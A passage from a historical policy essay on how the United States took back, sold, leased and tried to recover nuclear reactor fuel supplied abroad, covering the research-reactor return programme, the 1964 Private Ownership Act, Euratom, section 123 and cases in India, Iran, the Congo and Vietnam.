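Dounreay also accepted only HEU fuel, so operators who had switched to LEU at Washington's request could not empty a full pool by reprocessing, while those who had never converted could. Department officials warned that converted reactors might go back to HEU. The Belgian and German cases show that operators with a deadline would not wait for Washington, but they do not show a converted reactor returning to HEU. BR2 could not have converted, because no suitable LEU fuel existed for it.

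### The emergency shipments and the 1996 decision

In January 1994 American officials visited eleven reactors to find out which ones urgently needed to return spent fuel. The operators had asked the United States to take 970 fuel elements. The Department of Energy's *Urgent-Relief Acceptance of Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel* (1994) proposed accepting 409, from eight European reactors, and storing them in an existing pool at Savannah River. After meeting with residents near five possible ports, the department chose to bring the fuel in through an army terminal at Sunny Point, North Carolina, and move it from there by rail.

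South Carolina sued to stop the shipments. A federal district court sided with the state, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in 1995, after some of the fuel had arrived. The state had reason to worry that fuel sent to Savannah River for temporary storage would stay there indefinitely, because the United States had no permanent disposal site for spent fuel and the department was giving up reprocessing.

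About 900 people attended 17 public hearings on the full study. Some of them asked why the United States should take fuel from wealthy allies that could manage it themselves. The department answered that those allies would probably reprocess the fuel and keep using HEU.

On 13 May 1996 the department decided to accept spent fuel containing up to 19.2 tonnes of uranium, in about 22,700 elements from 41 countries. The fuel had to leave the reactor within ten years, and operators had three more years to cool and ship it. Rich countries would pay a fee, and the United States would cover the costs for the others.

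The offer came with conditions that served the conversion programme:

- A reactor that could run on LEU had to convert or agree to do so.
- An operator with both kinds of fuel generally had to send back the HEU first.
- Reactors that started up after the policy took effect could not take part.

The department also chose the time limit deliberately. It thought five years would be too short for operators to find other arrangements, and that some might refuse to convert. If it promised to take HEU fuel indefinitely, other countries would have little reason to develop their own means of disposal.

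It also hoped to avoid reprocessing the fuel, and planned to develop by 2000 a way of packaging it for direct burial. If that failed, Savannah River could separate the uranium after mixing in depleted uranium (mostly U-238) so that only LEU came out. The small amount of plutonium would stay in the waste.

### How much came back

By April 2004 the United States had received 160 casks from 27 countries, without an accident or a leak. The fuel contained about 0.7 tonnes of U-235. But this was much less than the department had expected, as the country totals in the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Supplement Analysis for the Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel Acceptance Program* (2004) show. These are some of its figures for fuel clad in aluminium, the more common of the two types in the programme:

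| Country | Elements expected by 2009 | Elements received by April 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2,981 | 1,530 |
| Canada | 2,831 | 84 |
| France | 1,962 | 0 |
| Belgium | 1,766 | 0 |
| Germany | 1,504 | 750 |
| Netherlands | 1,488 | 150 |
| Israel | 192 | 0 |
| Pakistan | 82 | 0 |
| Iran | 29 | 0 |

The agency reported that about 35 per cent of the expected elements had arrived. By its own country totals, 6,700 of 22,743 had arrived, or 29 per cent. Excluding the French and Belgian elements brings the totals into line with the higher figure, so the agency had probably stopped expecting them. By weight of uranium, only about 16 per cent had arrived.

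The Department of Energy's *Revision of the Record of Decision for a Nuclear Weapons Nonproliferation Policy* (2004) gives three reasons for the shortfall. Some reactors had used their fuel more slowly than expected, so they had less to return. Some countries had chosen to have their fuel reprocessed elsewhere. New types of LEU fuel were late, which delayed conversion at reactors that needed them.

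Slow use was fairly harmless, since the fuel was still due to come back. Reprocessing was what the programme was supposed to prevent, and it was open mainly to rich countries with their own nuclear industries. The three countries at the bottom of the table had little fuel, but in 2004 they raised much greater concern about weapons than Belgium or Canada. None of them had yet returned any fuel, and the 1996 policy did not oblige them to, because it was only an offer.

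Operators wanted the programme to continue, and in October 2003 a group of them petitioned the Energy Secretary, according to Messick and Taylor's *The United States Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel Acceptance Program*. A year later the department extended both deadlines by ten years, to 2016 for using the fuel and 2019 for returning it. It also admitted a new Australian reactor, which would have to run on an older type of LEU fuel until the new type was ready. In 2009 the programme began accepting some fuel that had not come from the United States.

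By Galan and Jackson's count, operators in 31 countries and Taiwan had returned 10,606 elements by 2019. The general offer ended in May of that year, but the United States will make exceptions case by case until May 2029, for example when a reactor shuts down or stops using HEU. Most of the fuel still to be returned was Japanese. In 2019 the National Nuclear Security Administration expected a final total of about 12,600 elements and 7.0 tonnes of uranium, or 55 per cent of the elements and 36 per cent of the uranium in its original forecast.

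Local disputes over storage continued. By 2019 the Idaho laboratory that stored the programme's other type of fuel could not accept any more. SRS Watch, a South Carolina group that monitors Savannah River, complained that the government had prepared the latest extension without public comment. The group wanted the fuel put in dry casks for eventual burial, and opposed reprocessing it in the site's ageing H-Canyon plant.

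In February 2026 the Department of Energy's *Amended Record of Decision* (2026) cancelled a 2022 plan for emptying the storage pool and returned H-Canyon to reprocessing spent fuel for its uranium. The uranium is meant for planned power reactors that need fuel enriched to just below 20 per cent. According to Nuclear News' *H Canyon restarts uranium recovery operations* (2026), the site's stock contains enough highly enriched uranium to make up to 19 tons of this fuel.

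The United States now wants uranium from abroad. The American Nuclear Society's *NNSA receives largest-ever HALEU shipment from Japan for use by U.S. industry* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the country received a record shipment from Japan of uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent, intended for American companies. This demand gives the government a commercial reason, which it lacked in 1988, to accept returns, at least while the new reactors need the fuel.

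Some returns are still mainly about security, and they can take decades. The last fuel from a Venezuelan research reactor reached South Carolina in 2026, according to the Savannah River Site's *SRS Supports NNSA in Landmark Venezuelan Fuel Receipt Mission* (2026). The reactor had shut down in 1991, and most of its fuel had left in 1999. Britain had supplied nearly all of the remaining fuel, although the return programme began with American fuel.

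### Why power-reactor fuel stayed abroad

In October 1977 President Carter's administration offered to take ownership of American power companies' spent fuel and store it for a one-time fee. It would also accept a limited amount from other countries if that helped to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Carter had halted commercial reprocessing in the United States earlier that year and wanted other countries to refrain too. A power company with somewhere to send its spent fuel would have less reason to reprocess it.

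Congress soon restricted the foreign half of the offer. Two 1978 laws required a general plan before the Department of Energy could receive foreign spent fuel for storage in the United States. The department's final impact statement on the storage policy, issued in 1980, still listed possible approaches, such as storing foreign fuel at American sites or encouraging countries to keep it abroad. Congress did not pass the Carter administration's storage bill, and the Reagan administration dropped the policy.

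The quantities would have made taking spent fuel back difficult anyway. The 1996 research-reactor programme took three years of study and drew opposition in several states, and it covered only 19.2 tonnes, about what one large power reactor discharges in a year. The United States also had too much spent fuel of its own. In 1994 the Energy Department expected that by 2020 it would have about 96,000 tonnes of nuclear waste needing permanent disposal. Spent fuel must stay isolated from the environment for up to a million years (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the only candidate site Congress has authorised for burying it, has no funding.

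Taking the fuel would also have been a less obvious gain for security. Spent power-reactor fuel contains too little U-235 to be useful in a bomb, and its plutonium cannot be used in one until someone reprocesses the fuel. The United States could therefore leave the fuel where it was and try to control reprocessing through consent rights. This was much cheaper, but it left the plutonium in the user's country. The Euratom agreement shows that the United States did not always have those rights.

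### Soviet and Russian take-back

The Soviet Union built power reactors in Eastern Europe and Finland, supplied their fuel, and generally required the spent fuel to be returned. This kept the plutonium out of its allies' hands, and a Soviet reprocessing plant in the Urals could use the uranium. The government also did not have to hold public hearings or face a lawsuit from the region that received the fuel.

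The arrangement became less dependable after the Soviet Union broke up. Russia began charging much more, and new environmental laws made it unclear whether spent fuel could be imported until parliament explicitly allowed it in 2001. Several Eastern European countries built their own storage. Finland stopped sending fuel in 1996, after its parliament decided that Finnish nuclear waste should stay in Finland. Users as well as suppliers can therefore end take-back, although Finland was never likely to make a bomb from the plutonium in its spent fuel.

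Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, now treats the return of spent fuel as one of the terms it can negotiate when it sells a reactor:

- **Iran:** Under a 2005 agreement, spent fuel from the Bushehr power plant must go back to Russia.
- **Bangladesh:** A 2017 agreement provides for the return of fuel from the Rooppur plant.
- **Turkey:** The 2010 agreement on the Akkuyu plant allows Russia to reprocess the spent fuel, but only if the two governments make a separate agreement.
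- **India:** A 1988 agreement for the Kudankulam plant required the fuel to go back to the Soviet Union. When the two countries revived the project ten years later, India won the right to keep it.

Russia has insisted that spent fuel be returned from Iran, where the concern about weapons was greatest, but dropped the requirement for India, which already had nuclear weapons and wanted to reprocess the fuel itself. A buyer without a nuclear industry may also want the supplier to take the fuel. But Russian law generally allows the waste from reprocessing to be sent back to the country that used the fuel, so the buyer may lose the plutonium and still have to bury the waste.

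Even if both sides honour a return clause, a lot of plutonium stays in the user's country for years, because the fuel has to cool before it can be shipped. If a reactor the size of Bushehr keeps its spent fuel for five years, about a tonne of plutonium, or 125 significant quantities, builds up at the site. During that time, the supplier depends on inspectors and on the difficulty of reprocessing, just as it would without a return clause.

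## Why the United States stopped owning the fuel it supplied

The United States gave up owning reactor fuel through several decisions between 1956 and 1973, mainly because of the cost of fuelling power stations. A small research reactor's uranium was worth tens of thousands of dollars, which the AEC could easily afford to lend. A large power station needed far more uranium, and somebody had to pay for it years before the reactor finished using it.

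### How much uranium a power station needs

At full power, a plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity burns up to 3.75 kg of U-235 a day, or about 1.4 tonnes a year. Israel's allowance of 6 kg would have lasted such a plant less than two days.

The fuel also ties up its owner's money for a long time. A typical large reactor replaces a third of its fuel every 18 months (Montange, 1986, *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery*), so each batch spends about four and a half years inside. Making the fuel beforehand and cooling it afterwards take more time. In 1957, American officials calculated that their existing foreign commitments would tie up 4,000 kg of U-235 inside the United States alone while contractors made it into fuel elements.

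Power companies borrow money to build plants that run for decades, and lenders want to know that the plants will have fuel. A five-year agreement like Israel's did not give lenders that assurance.

### The November 1956 supply terms

American officials wanted the terms that Eisenhower approved on 16 November 1956 to assure foreign customers of fuel for roughly the economic life of a reactor, which would make reactors easier to finance. The AEC would therefore write long-term fuel commitments into its agreements for cooperation. Officials also wanted to treat foreign customers as much like American ones as possible.

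Most of the terms were prices. The United States would charge about $16 a gram for U-235, and would pay $12 a gram for plutonium and $15 a gram for uranium-233, another isotope that reactors can make. Customers would get credit for any U-235 recovered in reprocessing, but they had to pay for turning the AEC's uranium hexafluoride into fuel elements. In March 1957 the AEC announced its reprocessing terms, which charged foreign and American operators the same. A power company could now estimate its fuel costs from delivery to reprocessing.

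These terms allowed the United States to keep ownership of the fuel, but in July 1957 Eisenhower set aside another 29,800 kg of U-235 for use abroad and offered it to foreign governments for sale or lease. Until 1964, American power companies could only lease their fuel, because the 1954 Act required government ownership at home.

### The sale to Euratom

In November 1958 the United States agreed to sell fuel to the six countries of Euratom on a much larger scale. Under Euratom's *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States of America* (1958), European companies would build nuclear plants with a total capacity of about 1,000 megawatts, most of it by the end of 1963. Senator John Pastore, whose subcommittee reviewed the agreement, expected American manufacturers to supply the reactors, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation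 with Euratom* (1959). The plants would cost up to $350 million, excluding fuel, and the United States would lend up to $135 million of that.

Under the 25-year agreement, the AEC would sell Euratom up to 30,000 kg of U-235, not counting any that Euratom later returned or passed on with American approval. That was enough to run 1,000 megawatts of capacity for a little over 20 years, at 1.4 tonnes a year. The uranium would have been worth $510 million at about $17 a gram, the price Eisenhower's 1957 figures imply. Power-reactor fuel was cheaper because it was less enriched, but even at two-thirds of that price the uranium would have cost about as much as building the plants.

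Euratom did not have to find all this money at once, because the AEC could let it pay for power-reactor fuel later. If Euratom then failed to pay, it had to return enough uranium to cover the amount in default, and it could not give anyone else rights over the uranium that would conflict with this duty. This worked much like a lien, a creditor's claim on property that secures a debt. The claim shrank as Euratom paid and ended when it had paid in full. Because the clause covered only payment, it would not have required Euratom to return fuel it had paid for, even if Euratom had broken its promises about how the fuel would be used.

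Title went to Euratom rather than to the power companies or their governments. Under its founding treaty, Euratom kept title to the nuclear material it bought and distributed the material to authorised users. This was close to the domestic American system, in which a public body owned the fuel and power companies only held it.

Ownership was not the only control that the United States loosened in this agreement:

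- **Inspection:** Euratom would inspect its own members' plants. Its inspectors would have access at all times and make their own measurements, while American officials would consult them and exchange visits.
- **Spent fuel:** The AEC was willing to reprocess the fuel, but it would normally give the recovered uranium and plutonium back to Euratom. Operators could also send spent fuel to other facilities.
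- **Enrichment:** Power-reactor fuel could contain up to 20 per cent U-235. The AEC could also supply 90 per cent fuel to research reactors, with up to 8 kg of U-235 in each load.

The United States kept the ban on military use, which also covered any plutonium made from American fuel. Transfers outside the community still needed its consent, and it could end the joint programme if Euratom's safeguards were not effective. Euratom had not yet inspected anything when the terms were agreed. By October 1960 three-person teams had started work, but Euratom was still compiling a master list of the materials and plants it had to control.

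### Euratom asks to lease

Demand for the new plants was weak. Fossil fuel had become cheaper in Europe, and the first round of invitations produced only one qualifying proposal, a 150-megawatt plant in southern Italy. Euratom's 1956 target was 15,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1968, but by 1960 Euratom was forecasting only 9,600 megawatts for 1970.

In the 1960 progress report that Lay circulated, the AEC and State Department said that Euratom had recently asked to lease the fuel for the joint power reactors instead of buying it on deferred payment. They listed the request among the programme's remaining problems.

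Euratom's reason was probably financial. At the 4 per cent a year that Japan paid, leasing $10 million worth of fuel would cost $400,000 a year, plus the value of whatever the reactor burned. A buyer on deferred payment would eventually owe the full $10 million and would recover part of it only after the spent fuel was reprocessed. The difference was considerable for companies that already doubted whether nuclear power would pay.

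Euratom asked to lease its fuel even though it had a treaty claim to own it, which suggests that it cared more about the cost than about title. American ownership helped Euratom because the US government paid for the stock of fuel. The request makes it hard to argue that the United States gave up ownership because customers resented it.

### What Congress changed in 1964

The AEC sent Congress a bill to end compulsory government ownership in March 1963. Congress passed it in amended form as the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964), which President Johnson signed on 26 August. The Act repealed the rule that the government must own all special nuclear material in the United States, and Congress set a timetable for moving power companies from leasing to ownership. The main dates are in *42 USC 2073* in the U.S. Code and in the annual report of the Atomic Energy Commission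 (1965):

| From | American power companies | Users abroad |
|---|---|---|
| July 1957 | Lease only | Lease or purchase |
| August 1964 | Lease or purchase | Lease or purchase |
| January 1969 | Toll enrichment also available | Toll enrichment also available |
| January 1971 | No new leases | No change under the Act |
| July 1973 | No leases at all | No change under the Act |

By 30 June 1973, American power companies had to buy their leased fuel or return it. The AEC could agree to buy back any fuel a company had not used, for no more than the AEC's current selling price.

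Plutonium passed into private ownership before uranium did. Until 1964 the government automatically owned any plutonium that a private American reactor made. The Act ended government claims that rested only on this rule, but the AEC kept title to the uranium it had leased out. *Review of Accountability Controls*, a later study of how the government tracked nuclear material, reports that very little material had passed from government to private ownership, but that private reactor operators had owned all their new plutonium since the Act. To give them a market for it, Congress required the AEC to buy this plutonium until the end of 1970, at no more than its value as reactor fuel.

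Congress also extended an existing provision on mortgages and other liens, which had covered only reactors and similar facilities, to special nuclear material. This made it easier for a power company that had to buy its fuel to offer the fuel as security for the loan.

### Toll enrichment

Under a lease, the AEC bought natural uranium from a mining company, enriched it and kept title to the enriched uranium. With toll enrichment, the power company buys the natural uranium itself, has it converted to uranium hexafluoride and delivers it to the enrichment plant. The plant's operator charges a fee for separating the isotopes and never owns the uranium.

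The amount of natural uranium the customer has to supply depends on how enriched the fuel must be and how much U-235 the plant leaves in its waste:

Natural uranium per kg of fuel = (E − W) / (0.7 − W)

Here E is the percentage of U-235 in the fuel and W is the percentage in the waste. For 3 per cent fuel and 0.2 per cent waste, each kilogram of fuel requires 2.8 / 0.5, or 5.6 kg, of natural uranium. A large power reactor that needs 20 tonnes of fuel a year would therefore need about 112 tonnes of natural uranium. Toll enrichment moved the cost of that uranium from the government to the power company, and it gave mining companies many possible customers instead of one.

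The government still owned the enrichment plants, and exports still required an agreement for cooperation. According to Montange, the United States was the only supplier of enrichment to the non-communist world until shortly before he wrote in 1986. During the 1960s, even a foreign customer with its own uranium had to bring it to the AEC and accept American conditions. The United States could give up title to the fuel partly because no one else sold enrichment, an advantage that ended when rival plants opened.

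### The hearings of 1963 and 1964

The AEC's main argument was about the budget. Montange, a lawyer who had advised uranium suppliers, writes that the agency feared having to tie up more and more federal money in fuel for power companies at home and abroad. It also thought companies would feel more secure if they owned their fuel and would therefore build more reactors.

The bill would make private ownership optional at first and compulsory later, according to a press release from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1964) issued before the June hearings. Industry representatives supported it, although the Atomic Energy Commission expected compulsory purchase to add 0.2 to 0.4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) to the cost of a kilowatt-hour. That would add $0.9 million to $1.8 million a year for the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey at full power. The Commission thought toll enrichment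 and more competition would cancel out the increase during the 1970s.

Uranium producers had more to lose. The AEC was almost their only customer, its stockpile already exceeded military needs, and its purchase commitments ended in 1970. Power companies would soon be free to look for cheaper uranium, and American producers feared competition from low-cost Canadian deposits and from South Africa, where uranium was a by-product of gold mining. Except for those that also held reserves abroad, the producers wanted to keep foreign uranium out of the American market.

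The AEC offered not to enrich foreign uranium for American reactors until July 1975. It expected civilian demand to reach about 8,000 tons a year by then, enough to keep the mines in business. Dean McGee, chairman of the Kerr-McGee Corporation, replied that a statement of the AEC's present intentions was not enough to justify long-term investment, and asked for a legal restriction. The committee's vice-chairman invited him to draft one. Much of his wording went into the Act, which barred the AEC from enriching foreign uranium for American reactors to the extent necessary to keep the domestic industry viable.

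The State Department warned that this restriction might violate American commitments to freer trade, including the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. The committee decided it did not, because the restriction was a condition on a government service. Foreign customers could still have foreign uranium enriched for their own reactors, at prices no lower than American customers paid.

These disputes were about imported uranium. The end of government ownership itself seems to have met little resistance. When Johnson signed the bill, he said it had received complete bipartisan support (*Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, 1964).

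### Cost, commerce, competition and safeguards

The cost of the government's fuel stock best explains the 1964 Act. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) estimated that ending the leases would spare the government an investment of $3 billion to $4 billion by 1980. At 4 per cent a year, companies leasing that much fuel would have paid the government $120 million to $160 million annually. But the government would have had to find the capital first, and the amount would have grown with every new reactor. Between 1962 and 1966, the AEC raised its forecast of American nuclear capacity in 1980 from 40,000 megawatts to 95,000.

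Cost explains the Euratom sale less well. The United States gave up title but allowed deferred payment, so it still financed the fuel, at least for some years. The advantage over a lease was that the debt would eventually end.

President Johnson gave a different reason, that compulsory government ownership was "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". This is partly convincing. In December 1963 the company behind Oyster Creek had become the first American power company to choose a nuclear plant on purely economic grounds, without government aid, and it was odd for such a company to own a reactor but not its fuel. But a wish for normal commerce would only have justified letting companies own their fuel, and Congress made them buy it even though this was expected to raise their costs. That requirement makes more sense as a way of getting the fuel off the government's books.

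The government also had enrichment plants that it no longer fully needed for weapons. In 1964 Johnson ordered cuts that would leave enriched uranium production 40 per cent below earlier plans by 1968. Toll enrichment offered a civilian use for some of that capacity, but the AEC had already proposed it in 1963, so the cuts cannot have been the original reason for the proposal.

Foreign competition mattered mainly for reactor sales. American companies were selling reactors that needed enriched fuel, and a customer who distrusted the supply could choose a design that ran on natural uranium. Some European governments, including those of France and West Germany, also wanted nuclear material free of American influence. In 1960 American officials heard that the Soviet Union might offer India a large power reactor on easy credit and without safeguards. The Atomic Energy Commission expected toll enrichment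 to encourage nuclear power and American reactor sales abroad.

Competition therefore gave the United States good reasons to promise fuel for decades and to offer credit, but it does not explain why the country would prefer selling to leasing. In 1960 its most important customer was asking for a lease, so leasing would have been the better way to attract buyers.

The last explanation is that safeguards had made ownership unnecessary. Congress certainly treated ownership and control as separate. It rewrote the 1954 Act's statement of purpose so that government control would cover special nuclear material "whether owned by the Government or others". Section 20 of the new Act preserved the existing power to control exported material through "governmental guarantees and security safeguards". American companies still needed a licence to hold the fuel, and the government kept its right to take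 back even privately owned material in a war or national emergency.

International inspection had made some progress by then. The United States had agreed with eleven countries that the IAEA would administer the safeguards on American supplies, and in 1964 the agency inspected the Yankee power reactor in Massachusetts for the first time. But this record was short, and the sale to Euratom came even earlier. Confidence in safeguards probably made it easier to give up ownership, since that did not have to mean giving up control, but it was not a reason to change a system that already provided both ownership and control.

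### Leases after 1964

Foreign leasing continued after the Act, because the Act changed a rule that had applied only inside the United States. Japan signed another lease two months after Johnson signed the Act. In December 1967 Congress (1967) allowed the AEC to provide toll enrichment "in lieu of sale or lease", apparently for Euratom's fuel, so lawmakers still saw leasing as a possible way to supply that fuel.

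Selling nevertheless became the normal arrangement for foreign customers after 1964, and the quantities soon exceeded those in any of the early leases. The limit on U-235 for Euratom rose from 30,000 kg in 1958 to 215,000 kg by 1973, and a proposal then before Congress would have raised it to about 583,000 kg.

Leasing lasted longest among users who had little money and needed only small quantities of fuel. The U.S. ban on leasing covered power companies but not university research reactors, many of which still leased their fuel in 1994. Japan signed a new lease in 1970, the last year American power companies could sign one.

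## Recovering fuel and stopping supply

On 31 October 1960, President Eisenhower received a briefing on how the United States could recover reactor fuel from a country that broke its agreement for cooperation. The AEC and State Department described the briefing in one sentence of the progress report that Lay circulated, mentioning "rights and sanctions" without listing them.

The agreements of the time gave them little to list. Neither Israel's agreement nor the lease the Netherlands had signed that March had a clause for recalling fuel after a breach. But under the longer agreements that covered power reactors, the United States could usually suspend the agreement and require the return of what it had supplied if a country broke its guarantees and did not correct the breach within a reasonable time. Two months after the briefing, the Dutch signed the new lease that let either side cancel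 after a breach. The briefing may have exposed a gap, or the timing may be a coincidence.

A supplier whose fuel is already abroad has four options. It can claim the fuel as its property, use a right of return written into the agreement, refuse consent when the holder wants to reprocess the fuel or pass it on, or stop sending more. The first two work only if the holder hands over the fuel. A refusal of consent is easier to obey, because the holder only has to leave the fuel as it is. Stopping supply needs no cooperation, but it does nothing about the fuel already delivered.

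### Heavy water for India

The United States also exported heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, so a reactor filled with it can run on natural uranium. According to the report from Lay, American controls covered 365 tons of heavy water abroad in September 1960.

In March 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission sold India about 21 tons of heavy water for CIRUS, a 40-megawatt research reactor that Canada was building near Bombay. India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. The contract did not provide for inspections or give the United States a right to take the heavy water back.

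A reactor of this kind makes a little under a gram of plutonium per megawatt per day, so at full power CIRUS could make 8 kg in seven or eight months. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from the reactor. India called this a peaceful nuclear explosion and maintained that it had kept its promise. The United States had warned India in 1970 that it did not regard any nuclear explosion as a peaceful use.

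The United States got nothing back. The State Department told Congress that India had probably replaced the American heavy water before making the plutonium. It had to withdraw this claim in 1976. American officials had no inspection rights, so they had not known whose heavy water was in the reactor.

Leasing would have suited heavy water better than fuel, because a reactor does not use up heavy water. As the owner, the United States could have asked for nearly all of the 21 tons back, and CIRUS could not have run again until India replaced it. But India would have had to agree to drain the reactor. Owning the heavy water also would not have given the United States ownership of the plutonium, since the uranium came from Canada and India. Inspections and a promise that explicitly ruled out explosions would probably have been more effective than ownership.

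### Section 123 after 1978

Congress responded to the Indian test with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which rewrote section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Every new agreement for cooperation must now contain nine provisions, unless the President grants an exemption. GAO listed the provisions in a 2011 review of American nuclear material abroad.

Several of these requirements close gaps in the Indian contract. The partner must not use American material, or plutonium made with American fuel or equipment, in any nuclear explosive device, whatever the purpose. A country without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, including material from other suppliers, or the United States will stop supplying it.

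The partner needs American consent to reprocess, enrich or transfer the material, and approval for where it stores highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. It must keep American material physically secure, and the same conditions apply to any plant it builds with sensitive American technology.

Safeguards must continue for as long as the partner has the material, even if the agreement ends. This was a problem in the 1960s. Brazil and the United States exchanged notes on whether the guarantees in an expired agreement still applied, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* reprinted the notes in 1965. The 1966 U.S. congressional hearings mention a Turkish diplomatic note recognising that the guarantees in Turkey's old agreement continued.

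The right of return is narrower than the other provisions. The United States can demand its material back from a country without nuclear weapons if that country explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The law does not require a right of return for lesser breaches, such as an unauthorised transfer, but an individual agreement can include one.

| | Lease with American title | Agreement under section 123 |
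|---|---|---|
| When the United States can ask for the material | On the return date, without a breach | After a nuclear explosion or the end of IAEA safeguards |
| What it can ask for | The leased uranium, normally still in the spent fuel | Material and equipment it supplied, and plutonium made with them |
| Reprocessing and transfer | The user needs permission | The user needs permission |
| If the agreement ends | The user returns the fuel | The user keeps the fuel, under continuing safeguards |

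Exercising a right of return can also be expensive. The 2008 agreement with India, for example, requires a country that takes its material back to pay the market value and the costs of removal, whereas a supplier that had leased the material would have nothing to refund.

Other parts of the Act deal with future supply. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of nuclear exports from the AEC, and its compilation *Nuclear Regulatory Legislation* includes a section on when those exports must end. A country loses American nuclear exports if it sets off a nuclear explosion or seriously breaches IAEA safeguards, though the President can waive the ban.

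Officials told GAO that by 2011 the United States had never exercised a right of return under any of its agreements. It had also never used its "fall-back" safeguards, which would replace IAEA inspections if they stopped. This is weak evidence about whether the rights would work, because the conditions for using them had arisen with few if any partners.

### Tarapur

The United States sold India low-enriched fuel for two American power reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay. Under a thirty-year agreement signed in 1963, the United States promised to supply all the enriched uranium the plant needed, and India promised to use no other. India could reprocess the spent fuel at home only if both governments determined that safeguards would work at the reprocessing plant.

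India accepted inspections at Tarapur but not at every one of its nuclear sites, so the 1978 Act required the United States to stop supplying it after a two-year transition. In May 1980 the NRC refused to license two shipments totaling about 38 tons of fuel. President Carter overruled it. The House voted to block the shipments, but the Senate allowed them by a margin of two votes.

Carter faced a difficulty because the consent right and the fuel supply were part of the same agreement. Indian officials argued that if the United States stopped supplying fuel, it would break the agreement and free India from its obligations. India could then reprocess the spent fuel already at Tarapur. At the rate for large power reactors, a plant of about 400 megawatts running at full output makes about 80 kg of plutonium a year, or ten significant quantities.

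In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would supply the fuel instead, with the safeguards and other terms of the 1963 agreement still in place. The United States could stop its exports without giving India a reason to reject inspection, but only because France took over the supply. India still had fuel, so the end of American exports put little pressure on it to open its other sites.

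The United States had more success refusing consent. It never agreed to let India reprocess the Tarapur fuel, and India stored the fuel at the site. When the agreement expired in 1993, India considered itself free of the American restriction but kept the fuel under IAEA safeguards. In 2010 the United States agreed to let India reprocess American-supplied fuel in new plants under IAEA inspection.

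If the United States had leased the Tarapur fuel, it could have demanded all of the fuel back. That right would have been of little use, because the United States did not want foreign power-reactor fuel and never took this fuel back.

### Tehran

The United States supplied Iran with a 5-megawatt research reactor, which started up in Tehran in 1967, and with about 5.6 kg of uranium enriched to around 93 per cent. The uranium reached Iran through the IAEA under a transfer contract, so it was probably sold. It contained about 5.2 kg of U-235, roughly a fifth of a significant quantity. Iran accepted IAEA safeguards on the uranium and promised to use it peacefully.

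After the 1979 revolution, the United States stopped supplying fuel to Iran. Iranian officials have complained that it also kept about $2 million Iran had already paid for a new batch. The reactor kept running, and Argentina later converted it to use uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent and supplied a new core. The cutoff therefore led indirectly to the kind of conversion that the United States was promoting elsewhere.

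None of Iran's old fuel had come back to the United States by 2004, and Iran is not among the 24 places that GAO listed in 2011 as having returned American HEU. Even a modern right of return would not have applied, because Iran had neither exploded a nuclear device nor ended its safeguards agreement.

A lease would have given the United States a clear claim to the fuel, because it would have been due back on a fixed date. But Iran's new government seems unlikely to have shipped bomb-grade uranium to the United States in the 1980s because a contract required it. At most, the claim might have helped in later negotiations.

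Iran could have had far more American fuel by then. The Ford and Carter administrations had negotiated over selling it power reactors, with tight controls on using American fuel to make plutonium. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, the two countries had reached an agreement by the summer of 1978, but the revolution nullified it. The United States therefore never learned whether a revolutionary government would respect those controls.

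### Kinshasa

The first fuel for the research reactor in Kinshasa changed owners three times. Belgium bought it from the United States in December 1958, when the Congo was a Belgian colony. In 1962 Belgium transferred it to the newly independent country through the IAEA, which held title only for an instant. The United Nations' *Agreement for the transfer of title to enriched uranium* (1963) lists the main batch as 10,049.78 grams, enriched to 19.78 per cent.

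The United States no longer owned any of this uranium, but the parties still obtained its approval for the transfer. It agreed on the understanding that the fuel and reactor would come under a project agreement between the Congo and the IAEA.

In 1971 the United States supplied the Congo with another 14.5 kg of uranium, enriched to about 20 per cent. The contract, in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Instruments Connected with the Agency's Assistance* (1971), set a maximum price of $2.222 per gram, or about $32,000 for the batch. The AEC could reduce the bill because it gave the IAEA up to $50,000 worth of material a year for research and medicine. The Congo may therefore have paid nothing, but the arrangement was still not a lease.

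Two unused fuel rods disappeared from the Congolese nuclear centre in the 1970s. Italian police recovered one from criminals in an undercover operation in 1998. The American broadcaster VOA reported in 2002 that the other was still missing, and that the IAEA had known about both losses since the mid-1970s but had not made them public. The centre dismissed the report of a second missing rod as an invention, even though the IAEA had confirmed it. According to another VOA report, the reactor's director had earlier told the writer Michela Wrong that a predecessor had lent out his keys.

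The rods were not a serious weapons risk. If they were like those in the 1962 agreement, each held about 180 grams of uranium, including 36 grams of U-235, and a thief would need about 2,100 of them for one significant quantity. The loss matters more as evidence of how badly the site protected its fuel, a problem that lasted for decades. A leaked American embassy cable from the 2000s, quoted in Global Issues' *WIKILEAKS* (2010), described nine unused rods in an unlocked storage room.

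None of the supplier's powers helped much. The Congolese government had not exploded a bomb or renounced safeguards, and the requirement for consent to transfers did not stop a thief. If the United States had still owned the rods, it could have claimed the one found in Italy. But the Italian police found that rod without relying on American ownership, and ownership would not have helped anyone find the other.

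### Dalat

The research reactor at Dalat in South Vietnam is the clearest case of the United States removing its fuel before a hostile government took over. The United States had sent the fuel in 1962, along with a small container of plutonium. Leasing was still normal for research reactors then, so the United States probably still owned the fuel, though press accounts of the mission do not mention the fuel's legal status. The two countries also had an agreement for cooperation in force, which they had extended in 1974 (State Department, *Atomic energy, cooperation for civil uses*, 1975).

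The reactor came under fire during the Tet offensive in early 1968 and shut down that year. Its fuel then stayed in a war zone for seven years. If the United States owned the fuel, it had good reason to recall it long before 1975 and could have done so without accusing anyone of a breach.

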